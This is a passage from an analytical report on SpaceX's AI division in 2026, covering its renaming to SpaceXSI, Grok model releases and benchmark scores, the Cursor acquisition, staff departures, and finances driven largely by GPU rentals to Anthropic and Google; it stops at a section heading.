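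On Sunday, 4 October, five days after signing the accord, Musk posted "No more AI / SI / It's better" on X. A user asked whether SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, and Musk replied, "Yes, we will make that change." According to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026), he gave no timetable or further details, and SpaceXAI did not immediately answer a request for comment.

In his first post, Musk uses "SI" as a replacement for "AI", as Trump does. Musk did not say that his company had built a machine that outperforms people at everything, so the new name is poor evidence that Grok's abilities have changed.

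SpaceX adopted the name SpaceXSI within weeks of Musk announcing it, but doubt was reasonable at first. He had announced it on a Sunday in a reply to a stranger, which is a weak commitment, and the next day the website and the X account still said SpaceXAI. TechSpot's *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will become SpaceXSI* (2026) recalled other things Musk had announced that never happened, including a cage fight with Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta.

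The clearest evidence is the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network, a sales program SpaceX launched in October for outside firms that help businesses install Grok or build products that work with it. Kovar (2026), in *SpaceX Launches Grok AI Partner Program*, reported on 28 October that more than 130 firms had joined the program's early phase, including the consulting companies Tech Mahindra, EPAM Systems and NTT Data. Kovar refers to both the business and the program as SpaceXSI throughout. There is also an @spacexsi account on X.

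SpaceX also renamed its AI segment "Super Intelligence" in its third-quarter filing, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). The quarter had ended on 30 September, four days before Musk's post, so SpaceX used the new name to report results from a period when the business was still called SpaceXAI.

The October change went further than July's only in renaming the segment from "AI" to "Super Intelligence". SpaceX had kept "AI" throughout the SpaceXAI period, perhaps because it still described the business accurately, but keeping it in the accounts would have been awkward once Musk had rejected the term. The new name has little accounting importance because the rules govern which businesses belong in a segment and what a company must disclose about them, but leave the name largely to the company. An investor comparing quarters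 can treat "AI" and "Super Intelligence" as the same segment unless SpaceX reports moving a business in or out.

Judging by SpaceX's own use since October, the division's name in December 2026 is SpaceXSI, but other people have kept using earlier names. Scott Blahauvietz, whose company Ahead is in the partner network, called the business "SpaceX AI" when he spoke to Kovar. Stanciuc and Mills listed Musk under xAI in their articles on the accord, almost three months after that name was dropped. A search for news about the division therefore has to include all three names, and a search for its legal obligations should begin with the X.AI companies.

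### How people received the names

Gizmodo mocked the new logo but called the name "a massive win for clarity". Its writer was tired of explaining that the Musk company behind Grok belonged to another Musk company, and of starting sentences with a lowercase letter. Readers could tell from "SpaceXAI" who owned the business and what it made.

"SpaceXSI" still showed the company's link to SpaceX but obscured its link to AI, since few people outside the government used "SI". TechSpot thought that another change so soon could confuse many people and doubted that the term would catch on. The summary of Chu (2026), *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, called it "another identity change" only months after the last. Frank joked about how awkward the name was to say.

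These reactions come from a few technology writers, who had to explain each change to their readers. Two resellers, Blahauvietz and Kelly Yeh, did not comment on the name in the remarks Kovar quotes. Blahauvietz talked about combining Grok with coding tools. Yeh, who runs a technology company in Virginia, saw an opening among customers who did not want to buy from Anthropic, Microsoft or Google, and wanted to know how SpaceX would keep clients' private data from leaking.

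### Why the names changed

There are three common explanations for the changes: SpaceX was absorbing xAI, it wanted to appeal to investors, and Musk wanted to please Trump. Each explains one change better than the other.

The integration of xAI into SpaceX best explains the July renaming. Musk gave this reason in May, when he said that xAI's products would become SpaceX products. It also fits SpaceX's earlier purchase of xAI and refinancing of its debts. The new name had an obvious use in showing customers and lenders that SpaceX backed Grok.

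There is evidence that the work itself was being combined by the autumn. SpaceX runs the partner network, and the executive who appears to lead it, Ashley Hickey, came from Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that SpaceX bought in the summer. Blahauvietz told Kovar that much of the program came from what Cursor had brought with it. This shows one AI business joining another inside SpaceX, but it is little evidence of whether Grok's developers work more closely with rocket engineers, which is what the merger was supposed to achieve. Integration also can't explain the October name change, because "SpaceXSI" connects the division to SpaceX no more firmly than "SpaceXAI" did.

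It is plausible that the new name was meant to appeal to investors, but the evidence is indirect. SpaceX told buyers in its June share sale that most of its value would come from AI, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* (2026). Gizmodo makes a similar point about the prospectus, in which SpaceX put its "total addressable market", the sales it would make if it won every possible customer, at $28.5 trillion. The June registration statement also lists SpaceX under industry code 7370, which covers computer programming and data processing. If SpaceX wanted investors to see it as an AI company, it had good reason to put its name next to "AI".

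The timing fits less well with the idea that the name was meant to help sell the new shares, because SpaceX missed the best opportunity to use it. Musk announced the name in May, while SpaceX was preparing to sell shares, but the division did not adopt it until more than three weeks after trading began. SpaceX used the name "xAI" when it made its case for the merger in the S-1.

The share price still mattered to large shareholders after June because they had agreed not to sell for a period after the offering. Fortune (2026) reported that this restriction would start to lift with the August results, and that roughly 900 million more shares would become available after the third-quarter results. Earlier investors therefore had an interest in keeping enthusiasm for AI high through the autumn. But nobody has produced a statement or document linking the name to that interest, and the shares fell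 11% after the August results despite the new name.

Political alignment is by far the best-supported explanation for the October change. Musk visited the White House on 29 September, the day Trump signed the order, and adopted Trump's term within the week. The only reason Musk gave in his posts was that "SI" was "better". Pleasing Trump would also make commercial sense, since the government is one of SpaceX's most important customers.

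The other signers' behavior also suggests that the new name was Musk's choice. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia all sent executives to sign the accord and were exposed to the same enthusiasm from Trump, but his wishes alone did not lead them to change their names. Zuckerberg has reportedly started saying "super intelligence", but Meta had not renamed Meta AI when TechSpot looked in October, and OpenAI still has "AI" in its name.

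This evidence does not show Musk's motive. He may sincerely prefer the term, or he may have enjoyed the joke and the attention. No report describes Trump asking him to rename the division or offering anything in return. Political alignment does not explain the first change, because Musk announced SpaceXAI more than four months before Trump's speech at the United Nations.

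## What the AI division makes and who runs it

When xAI was a separate company, it had to persuade investors to pay for each new data center. Now it is a division funded by SpaceX, whose managers can also change what it makes, bring in new people and close its projects. In 2026 they turned it toward tools for programmers and office workers, merged into it a coding company that cost $60 billion, and cut most of the team that worked on images and video.

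### Products and users

Grok is still the division's main product, and SpaceX sells it in many packages. Individuals can subscribe to SuperGrok Lite, SuperGrok or SuperGrok Heavy, each of which gives more access than the last. In its June registration statement, SpaceX also listed Grok Business for small and medium-sized teams, Grok Enterprise for larger organizations and xAI Gov for government customers. Developers can build Grok into their own software through the Grok API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send text to Grok and receive answers. They pay by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word.

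Grok Voice handles speech, and Imagine generates pictures and video. SpaceX was also developing Macrohard, a system that would operate computers as people do and eventually run an entire software company.

By the end of November the range included more agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The Chinese news report *Cursor更名Grok Build* (凤凰网, 2026) lists Grok Bot for office work, Grok Build for programming and Grok Origin for storing the code that agents work on, alongside the chatbot and the API.

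The division's user numbers are hard to interpret because they combine Grok with X, which supplies Grok with text and users. SpaceX's main figure, monthly active users, covers everyone with an account who used Grok or X in a browser or mobile app in the previous 30 days. Someone who uses only X counts as one user, and so does someone who uses both, because SpaceX tries to remove duplicates by comparing sign-ins. The figure leaves out people without an account and those who reach Grok only through another company's software.

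SpaceX separately counts the people within this total who used Grok's AI features. That smaller number is the better comparison with other chatbots' user counts, although someone who asked Grok one question in a month counts the same as someone who works with it all day. The totals are estimates, and SpaceX warns that active accounts may include fake accounts and bots.

### Grok models since July 2026

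SpaceXAI released three main models in less than three months under its new name. The best independent comparison comes from Artificial Analysis, in *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) and later rankings. The firm runs a set of tests on each model and combines the results into one index. It changed the tests several times in 2026, so scores from different months are not comparable. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 60 in July, 62 in August and 50 in early September. The gap between models in the same month is more useful than a model's change in score over time.

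| 2026 | Grok | Anthropic's best | OpenAI's best | Google's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 54 (Grok 4.5) | 60 (Claude Fable 5) | 59 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 50 or lower |
| August | 61 (Grok 4.6) | 63 (Claude Opus 5) | 61 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 61 or lower |
| Early September | 47 or lower (Grok 4.6) | 53 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 53 (GPT-6 Astra) | 47 or lower |
| October | 50 or lower (Grok 4.7) | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 57 (GPT-6 Astra) | 50 (Gemini 4 Argon) |

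"Or lower" marks companies whose best model was not among the leaders Artificial Analysis named, so that model cannot have scored higher than the last one on the list.

#### Grok 4.5

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July, two days after taking its new name, and aimed it at coding and office tasks more than at chat. It trained the model with Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX was about to buy. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Musk calling it "an Opus-class model" (Opus is a series of Anthropic models) but faster and cheaper. Grok 4.5 scored 54 in independent testing and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56, which roughly supports the comparison. However, Anthropic had already released a better model, Fable 5, in June.

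Grok 4.5 was unusually cheap for its ability. The average task in the index cost 31 cents with Grok 4.5, $1.04 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 with Fable 5. It was also much better than earlier Grok models. It scored 18 points above Grok 4.3 and five points below the later Grok 4.6 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On a separate index of coding agents, Grok 4.5 scored 76, compared with 80 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 77 for Fable 5.

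#### Grok 4.6

Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August. According to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), SpaceXAI trained it for longer, partly on AI-generated data meant to improve its reasoning. Engineers then refined it in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, which SpaceXAI used Grok 4.5 to improve, a model learns from sample requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds.

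Grok 4.6 scored 61, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and within two points of Claude Opus 5, the closest Grok came to the lead between July and October. The technology site tbreak reported that Grok 4.6 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 57.5% to 56.7% on one test of agents, but lost by 65.9% to 73% on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering. It also relayed VentureBeat's view that the results were better evidence that Grok had improved since version 4.5 than that it led its rivals overall.

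SpaceXAI kept the price at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 5. But the average cost of a task in the index rose from 31 cents to 84 cents, so customers could pay more for the same job. The cost for Kimi K3, a Chinese model, fell from 94 cents to 84 cents over the same weeks, so changes to the tests do not explain the increase.

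#### Grok 4.7

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 on 21 September. It trained a new, larger base model for this version (a base model is the product of the first phase of training). SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) also describes a longer run of reinforcement learning on harder tasks, many of which take hours. The company trained the model to work with Grok Bot, which can split a job among several agents and have them check each other's output.

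The announcement compares Grok 4.7 with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 on seven tests. Grok beat Sol on five of them and Fable 5.1 on three, with its clearest wins in legal work and electrical engineering. One of the seven tests came from Cursor, which SpaceX owned by then. The comparison leaves out GPT-6 Astra, which had tied with Fable 5.1 for first place when Artificial Analysis updated its index about two weeks earlier. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that GPT-6 Astra beat Grok 4.7 on the electrical engineering test.

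In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the top five places, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so Grok 4.7 was at least eight points behind the leader. Grok had kept improving, but its rivals released stronger models within weeks of its best showing in August, leaving it with an advantage only in price.

### The purchase of Cursor

Cursor, made by a startup called Anysphere, was a code editor in which programmers could ask an AI model to write, change or check software. They could choose which company's model to use.

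SpaceX wanted Cursor because Grok was behind in coding, one of the most profitable uses of AI. Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported in April that some SpaceX engineers had been slow to adopt Grok for technical work because rival tools were more effective. Some people at xAI were using Anthropic's Claude to write code. That month, the AI division and Cursor agreed to develop AI together. According to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026), the agreement allowed for either a $10 billion investment in Cursor or a $60 billion purchase of the company later in the year.

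xAI was meanwhile building a coding agent of its own, Grok Build, which it released to paying subscribers on 14 May. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Unveils First Coding Agent in Bid to Rival Anthropic* (2026) called it the company's first push into professional coding. The agent ran in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. In xAI's *Introducing Grok Build*, the company described a "plan mode", in which users could approve or rewrite the agent's plan before it started work.

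SpaceX exercised its option to buy Cursor shortly after the June share sale, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026). The purchase closed on 14 August. The two were still separate companies when they trained Grok 4.5, though some articles in July described Cursor as part of SpaceX.

SpaceX paid for Cursor in shares, as it had for xAI. Cursor then brought in $608 million of revenue by the end of September, 凤凰网 reports from SpaceX's accounts. Those sales cover about seven weeks, which is equivalent to about $4.6 billion a year, so SpaceX paid roughly 13 times Cursor's annual revenue. This is a high price even for a fast-growing company, and whether it was worth paying depends on how much Cursor's customers and staff help Grok.

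When Musk first addressed Cursor's staff in August, he reportedly said that Tesla and SpaceX dominated their industries while xAI had "fallen behind", and that he wasn't used to losing. *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026) relays this account from The Information, a technology news site, which based it on five unnamed insiders.

#### From Cursor to Grok Build

On 30 November SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build, the name xAI had given its terminal agent in May. According to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), the name now covers both the editor and the terminal tool. The terminal tool kept its appearance but switched to Cursor's harness, the software that gives a model access to files and tools and manages its work on a task. Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) credits that harness with making Cursor popular.

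SpaceX renamed the product and rewrote the window in which users manage their agents. The window now responds three times as fast and can handle dozens or even hundreds of agents at once. SpaceX says a small team used Grok Build's agents to finish the rewrite in weeks instead of months. Existing users kept their editor and saved sessions. The terminal tool can import settings from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and continue work that a programmer began there or in OpenAI's Codex.

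The new name could still drive customers away. Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, argues that developers chose Cursor partly because it seemed neutral about which model they used, and that SpaceX has now put its own model's name on it. Users can still select models from Anthropic and Google, as well as several with freely downloadable weights, but SpaceX cannot guarantee that choice because its competitors supply many of those models.

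OpenAI announced in August that it would cut off Cursor's access to its models on 12 November. It later postponed the cutoff without setting a new date. If OpenAI withdraws, programmers who prefer its models will have a good reason to move to Codex, and SpaceX will lose part of what it paid for.

### Leadership, departures and layoffs

Musk is SpaceX's chief executive and chief technical officer, and he appears to direct the AI division closely. Wayt reports in *The SpaceXAI Exodus* that xAI's eleven other founders have all left.

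Executives from elsewhere in SpaceX now take part in the AI business. Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, presents the division's results to investors. After reports about its data centers, he said that SpaceX had not given up on its own AI services, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. Former Cursor staff also have influence, most visibly in the partner network. Kovar reports that one member of the network, Ahead, joined because it was already a Cursor partner.

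More than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on Grok left between the merger and late May. Some resigned, while SpaceX laid off or fired others. Meta and Thinking Machines, another AI company, hired some of them. Free Malaysia Today's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble* (2026) reports that the departures affected the teams responsible for Grok's coding and voice features and for the infrastructure for building new frontier models. Musk had said in March that he was rebuilding the company "from the foundations up", so he presumably wanted some of these people to go.

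#### The Grok Imagine team

In November SpaceX laid off about 60 people, most of the team behind its image and video generator, Imagine, The Information reported in *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. A few employees stayed to keep the service running, and the division was concentrating its resources on coding tools and Grok Bot, according to 钛媒体's Chinese report *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品*. Customers can still use Imagine, but its future is uncertain without a full team.

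Later that month, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) relayed a claim that Musk had renamed the engineers' chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete". The sarcastic name is weak evidence of company policy, though it fits what he had reportedly told Cursor's staff in August.

### Whether integration brought more resources

SpaceX has given the division more money than xAI could easily have raised alone. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026) reports that SpaceX's capital spending on AI, mainly for equipment and buildings, was $15.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026. xAI's last funding round had brought in $13.5 billion by the end of 2025. An independent xAI funded only by share sales would have needed a larger round every three months to sustain that spending.

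The division's computing capacity also grew, from 0.4 gigawatts in June 2025 to 1.4 gigawatts a year later. The merger explains only part of this growth, because xAI was independent for the first seven of those twelve months and had announced its $20 billion data center in Mississippi before SpaceX bought the company.

SpaceX rents some of that capacity to Anthropic and Google instead of using it all for Grok. The Next Web reports that SpaceX's engineers had been unable to fully use the first Colossus, which was not uniform enough to join a larger training system. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX can cancel the rental contracts with 90 days' notice if Grok needs the chips. The division therefore has a large reserve, but more chips would not have helped Grok much if its engineers could not fully use the ones they had.

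Cursor is a clearer example of something SpaceX could provide and xAI probably could not. The $60 billion price was nearly a quarter of xAI's value in the merger. If xAI had been the buyer, Anysphere's owners would have had to accept shares in a private company with heavy losses, whereas they could eventually sell SpaceX's shares on the stock market. But the partnership had produced Grok 4.5 before SpaceX owned Cursor, so the division did not need to buy the company to learn from it. Cursor might not have cooperated so closely, though, without the prospect of a sale at that price.

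### Whether it cost independence and research staff

xAI had less independence to lose than its critics sometimes imply. Musk controlled it before the merger and controls it now, and it had already given up its status as a benefit corporation. What it lost was a separate budget and separate investors. Someone who believed in rockets but doubted Grok could once invest in SpaceX without paying for xAI. Now Grok competes with Starship for money and with paying tenants for chips, and SpaceX can settle both contests without asking outside investors to fund the AI business on its own merits.

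The loss of research staff is well documented, but the evidence that integration caused it is weaker. About half of the founders had left by March, a month after the merger, which allowed little time to combine the two companies' work. Competitors were also hiring, and Musk was removing people as part of his rebuilding. The merger may have encouraged some people to leave, especially those who had joined a small laboratory and did not want to work for a rocket company, but the reports do not distinguish these departures from the others.

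The departures also didn't stop the division from training models. Grok gained 23 points between versions 4.3 and 4.6, then got a new, larger base model in September, after the infrastructure team had lost people. Cursor's engineers probably replaced some of the lost coding expertise, but they were less obvious replacements for specialists in voice or video. SpaceX did not try to replace the people who left Imagine, since it had chosen to dismiss them.

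## An AI developer or a landlord of computing power: what the accounts show

In the third quarter of 2026 the AI division earned most of its revenue by renting out computers, and one customer, Anthropic, paid about two-thirds of the total. Grok brought in far less, although SpaceX was still spending billions of dollars a quarter to develop it.

### Selling models and renting chips

An AI developer trains models and sells access to them, usually through subscriptions or per-token fees. It pays for training before it has any customers, and a competitor's better model can take those customers away. But if a model succeeds, the developer can sell the same model to millions of people.

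A landlord of computing power buys chips, houses them in a data center and charges other companies to use them. It doesn't need a good AI model of its own. Its revenue depends on how many chips it has and what tenants will pay for each, so it usually has to buy more chips to earn more. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have long rented out computers this way, and newer companies known as neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, specialize in AI chips.

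The AI division develops AI and rents out computing power, and it also sells advertising on X. In the first half of 2025, advertising brought in $870 million of its $1,465 million in revenue, or 59%, so the division was then mainly an advertising business that also ran an expensive AI laboratory.

### Segment results

The table shows the AI segment's results in billions of dollars. The 2025 figures come from SpaceX's recast accounts, which include xAI's and X's results from before SpaceX owned them.

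| Period | Revenue | Operating result | Capital spending | Capital spending per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, full year | 3.20 | −6.36 | 12.7 | $4.00 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.82 | −2.47 | 7.7 | $9.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.56 | −1.26 | 15.8 | $6.20 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 7.56 | about +0.4 to +1.0 (estimate) | 16.4 | $2.20 |

The investor Tunguz took the 2025 capital spending figures from the S-1. SpaceX (2026) published the figures for the first two quarters of 2026 in its August results, and EconoTimes reported the third quarter's revenue and capital spending from the company's filing.

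SpaceX spreads the cost of capital spending over the equipment's expected life, as depreciation, instead of deducting it all from the operating result when it pays the bill. A $30,000 chip that it expects to use for five years would lower the operating result by $6,000 a year. The division can therefore report a profit in a quarter when it spends more than twice its revenue on new equipment.

The segment's revenue grew suddenly. It was $3.0 billion in 2023 and $2.6 billion in 2024, according to S-1 figures collected by jmaietta. Revenue in 2025 was only slightly higher than in 2023, but revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was more than twice the total for 2025.

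The third quarter was also the division's first profitable one, according to 杨 in *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3*. The profit in the table is an estimate. SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.79 billion, of which Connectivity made $2.37 billion, leaving $0.42 billion for Space and AI combined. The AI division therefore made about $0.4 billion if Space broke even, or almost $1 billion if Space lost $542 million, as it had in the second quarter.

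SpaceX prefers another measure, adjusted EBITDA, which leaves out depreciation and staff pay in shares, among other things. By that measure the AI division had already made $1.1 billion in the second quarter, when its operating loss was $1.3 billion. Most of the difference was $1.9 billion of depreciation and amortization (the equivalent for assets such as patents). Adjusted EBITDA is a poor guide to a business that rents out chips, because it leaves out one of the main costs, the chips' loss of value.

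The division's expenses still looked like a developer's. In the second quarter it spent $2.2 billion, or 57% of its costs, on research and development, and $1.1 billion on the direct costs of serving customers. Research spending had fallen by $0.2 billion since the first quarter while direct costs had risen by $0.65 billion, as you would expect if SpaceX had moved some chips from training Grok to serving tenants.

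### The agreements with Anthropic and Google

SpaceX signed its agreements with Anthropic in May 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026) describes about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs in Colossus and Colossus II, with supporting storage and networks. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while SpaceX brought the capacity into service. After the first three months, either company could cancel with 90 days' notice.

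At the full rate, those terms were worth about $45 billion over three years. 凤凰网's *Anthropic成SpaceX最大单一客户* (2026) reports that the companies later enlarged the deal, which documents for Anthropic's own share sale put at up to $120.5 billion through 2029. The payments reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026. Thirty months at that rate, through May 2029, would total $93 billion, and Anthropic will have paid at most about $13 billion before that December. The higher total therefore suggests a later end date as well as more computing power.

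The enlarged deal also commits Anthropic for longer. There are now two agreements, and the companies can first give notice on one in January 2027 and on the other in March. According to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, Anthropic could leave the first by early April and the second by the end of May. Under the June terms, it could have left by early November 2026.

Musk wrote on X in May about the short notice period: "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's." The next day the staff of the SEC, the US securities regulator, asked SpaceX about filing the agreements, which would have made their text public. SpaceX's case for not filing them rested on the 90-day exit, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That argument weakened once the companies postponed the first exit date, and by then the contract was bringing in a third of SpaceX's revenue.

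Google followed in June, agreeing to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and related equipment, or roughly $30 billion in total, according to The Next Web. SpaceX was to phase in the capacity through September at a reduced fee. If it missed the 30 September deadline, Google could leave after a one-month grace period or accept fewer GPUs and pay proportionately less. After 31 December either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, Particle News reports, so Google could leave by the end of March 2027.

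Anthropic's original deal works out to about $3,850 per GPU per month, and Google's to about $8,360. A likely reason is the age of the chips, since Anthropic's original allocation included part of the first Colossus. The comparison is rough because the agreements also cover other equipment.

SpaceX also has smaller tenants. ICTbusiness names the AI startup Reflection AI as one, and SpaceX had agreed to provide Cursor with GPUs before buying the company.

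#### The contracts' guaranteed value

In August SpaceX announced $14.1 billion of "contracted sales" from its cloud agreements, counting only the period in which neither side can cancel. The Anthropic and Google deals, as they then stood, had a combined headline value of about $75 billion. Six months' payments from both companies would total $13 billion, so the $14.1 billion is roughly what one would expect from a commitment of a few months followed by 90 days' notice.

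SpaceX had therefore secured less than a fifth of the headline value. The rest depends on both companies wanting to continue. The $120.5 billion in Anthropic's documents is not guaranteed either, because it is the most Anthropic would pay if it stayed for the full term.

#### Why rivals do business with each other

Google said it was renting GPUs from SpaceX because it was short of computing power. It called them "bridge capacity" to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses. A company that waits for a new data center can lose customers to rivals that already have chips, so Google would lose sales if it didn't rent.

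Anthropic has the same incentive, but Musk could end the contracts and take back the computers that Claude depends on. Anthropic has reduced that risk by also renting from the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda, 杨 reports. Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data under its agreements with SpaceX, so SpaceX doesn't gain rights to Claude by hosting it.

SpaceX's motive is clearest for chips it cannot use itself. The $30,000 chip in the earlier example loses $500 of value a month, whether it is busy or idle. If SpaceX's engineers have no use for it, Anthropic's payment of $3,850 turns that loss into a large contribution, even after electricity and repairs. Idle chips were a real problem at the first Colossus, which SpaceX had struggled to use fully for training.

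Renting chips to Anthropic helps a competitor whose models have consistently outscored Grok, but refusing would cost SpaceX all of the rent and hurt Anthropic only to the extent that it could not find chips elsewhere. SpaceX calls its approach "dual monetization", meaning that it can earn money from its own models or from other companies' models, and move chips between the two when a contract ends. If Claude keeps winning customers from Grok, SpaceX at least receives part of what they pay through Anthropic's rent.

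### How much of the revenue is rent

In the second quarter of 2026, new cloud agreements brought in $1.6 billion of the division's $2.56 billion in revenue:

1.6 ÷ 2.56 = 62.5%

Advertising on X accounted for another $367 million, or 14%. The remaining revenue, about $594 million or 23%, came mainly from subscriptions to Grok and X, and was the part most like an AI developer's. It was 25% higher than the equivalent revenue in the first quarter, but rent had grown in two months from almost nothing to nearly three times as much as this revenue.

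Nearly all the rent came from one company. According to The Next Web, SpaceX disclosed in its filing that an unnamed "Customer B" had provided 19.5% of its revenue that quarter. That share comes to $1.52 billion.

For the third quarter, SpaceX disclosed $538 million of advertising revenue and $7.02 billion from "solutions and infrastructure", a category that combines rentals, Cursor and subscriptions. The filing again gave Customer B's share of SpaceX's $14.6 billion in revenue, which was 34.5%, or about $5.0 billion. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that the customer is Anthropic. Subtracting Customer B's $5.0 billion and Cursor's $608 million from solutions and infrastructure leaves about $1.4 billion for subscriptions and any other rentals.

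| Source of revenue | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Rent from Anthropic | $1.5 billion (60%) | $5.0 billion (67%) |
| Cursor | none | $0.6 billion (8%) |
| Advertising on X | $0.4 billion (14%) | $0.5 billion (7%) |
| Other tenants, Grok and X subscriptions, and other sales | $0.7 billion (26%) | $1.4 billion (18%) |

The division was mainly a landlord, but the exact share of its revenue that came from rent is unclear, mainly because of the last row. If Grok and X subscriptions and other sales stayed at about $0.6 billion, other tenants paid $0.8 billion and rent was 77% of revenue. If all $1.4 billion came from subscriptions and other sales, rent was 67%. The actual share is almost certainly between the two, since Google was already paying a reduced fee and SpaceX also reported greater adoption of Grok.

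Even with Cursor included, the division's sales of AI products came to no more than $2.0 billion, or 26% of its revenue. Rent will probably become even more important in the fourth quarter, because Anthropic's monthly payments rise from an average of $1.7 billion in the third quarter to about $3.1 billion in December. Three months at the December rate would exceed the division's total third-quarter revenue.

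### Whether this is a sound business

#### The case for it

Two of the strongest AI companies chose to rent from SpaceX, and one of them soon wanted much more. This is good evidence that SpaceX can build data centers quickly and run them well enough for demanding customers. The accounts also improved quickly. *SpaceX postQ* (Patra and Kapadia, 2026) found that second-quarter revenue was 14.6% above analysts' average forecast, and that analysts sharply raised their profit forecasts afterwards.

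Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports that AI revenue also beat forecasts in the third quarter, by about $1.1 billion. SpaceX's net profit of $4.4 billion that quarter is less useful as evidence because more than a third of it came from outside the company's ordinary operations. Operating profit was $1.6 billion lower.

Musk has told investors that the spending on AI could pay for itself in under a year, according to Vested Finance's *SpaceX's big earnings reality check*. The contracts make this fairly plausible. At December's rates, Anthropic and Google will together pay about $4.0 billion a month. The division's capital spending from January 2025 to September 2026 was $52.7 billion, which those payments would match in 13 months. That total includes Grok's chips and unfinished buildings, so the payments could cover the purchase price of the equipment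 the two companies use in less time.

This calculation counts revenue but not electricity, repairs, staff or interest, so the true payback period would be longer. It also assumes that both tenants stay, though from December their agreements guarantee only about four to six months of payments.

Musk's target of $100 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026 depends on the same contracts. Annualized revenue is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year, and SpaceX's was $58 billion in the third quarter. The increase in Anthropic's payments would add $17 billion, and Google's full fee would add as much as $11 billion. With help from Starlink and Cursor, SpaceX could come close to the target, but two customers could withdraw a large part of that revenue within months.

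#### Dependence on a few tenants

Anthropic has replaced the US government as SpaceX's largest customer. The next-largest customer in the third quarter, which 杨 thinks may be several government agencies counted together, provided 16.6% of revenue. If Anthropic had paid nothing that quarter and SpaceX's costs had stayed the same, SpaceX's operating profit of $2.8 billion would have been a loss of $2.2 billion.

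If Anthropic or Google left, SpaceX could rent the chips to somebody else. While demand exceeds supply, an empty data center is valuable, and a short contract lets SpaceX raise the price. But Anthropic and Google are most likely to leave when computing power becomes plentiful, either because their own data centers have opened or because demand for AI has slowed. SpaceX would then be looking for new customers when they are hardest to find. Google describes its contract as a bridge, which indicates that it expects to need the chips only for a while.

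Demand could weaken across the industry. The research firm Gartner forecasts that data center owners will need $8.5 trillion through 2030 but receive at most $3.6 trillion in AI-related revenue, according to EconoTimes. Craig Moffett of the research firm MoffettNathanson argues that the boom ultimately needs paying customers outside the technology sector. SpaceX does not disclose in its filing which industries its cloud customers belong to, but the known ones are all technology companies. Their ability to keep paying depends on whether businesses in other industries buy Claude and Gemini.

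Musk shares some of this pessimism about other landlords. He expects most of the 200 or more neoclouds to fail or merge because lenders have almost stopped financing companies that have no substantial revenue outside AI data centers. He points out that SpaceX also has Starlink and rockets. Starlink's profits could cover any losses from renting out computing power, which makes SpaceX less likely to run out of money but doesn't make the rental business itself any safer.

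#### The falling value of chips

Nvidia regularly introduces faster chips, and tenants will pay less for old ones once new ones can do more work for the same electricity. Suppose SpaceX spent $40 billion on equipment, close to the division's capital spending in the first nine months of 2026. Spread over five years, the cost is $8 billion a year. If the equipment is worth using for only three years, the cost rises to $13.3 billion a year. The extra $5.3 billion a year would exceed the division's annualized third-quarter profit, even at the top of the estimated range.

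A fast payback would largely answer this objection, because a chip's obsolescence in its fourth year matters little if tenants have paid for it in the first two. SpaceX could also keep using older chips for Grok's inference, which is less demanding than training a frontier model. But a fast payback requires high rents and full occupancy for at least a year, so this reply depends on the assumption that Anthropic and Google will stay.

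#### Spending above revenue

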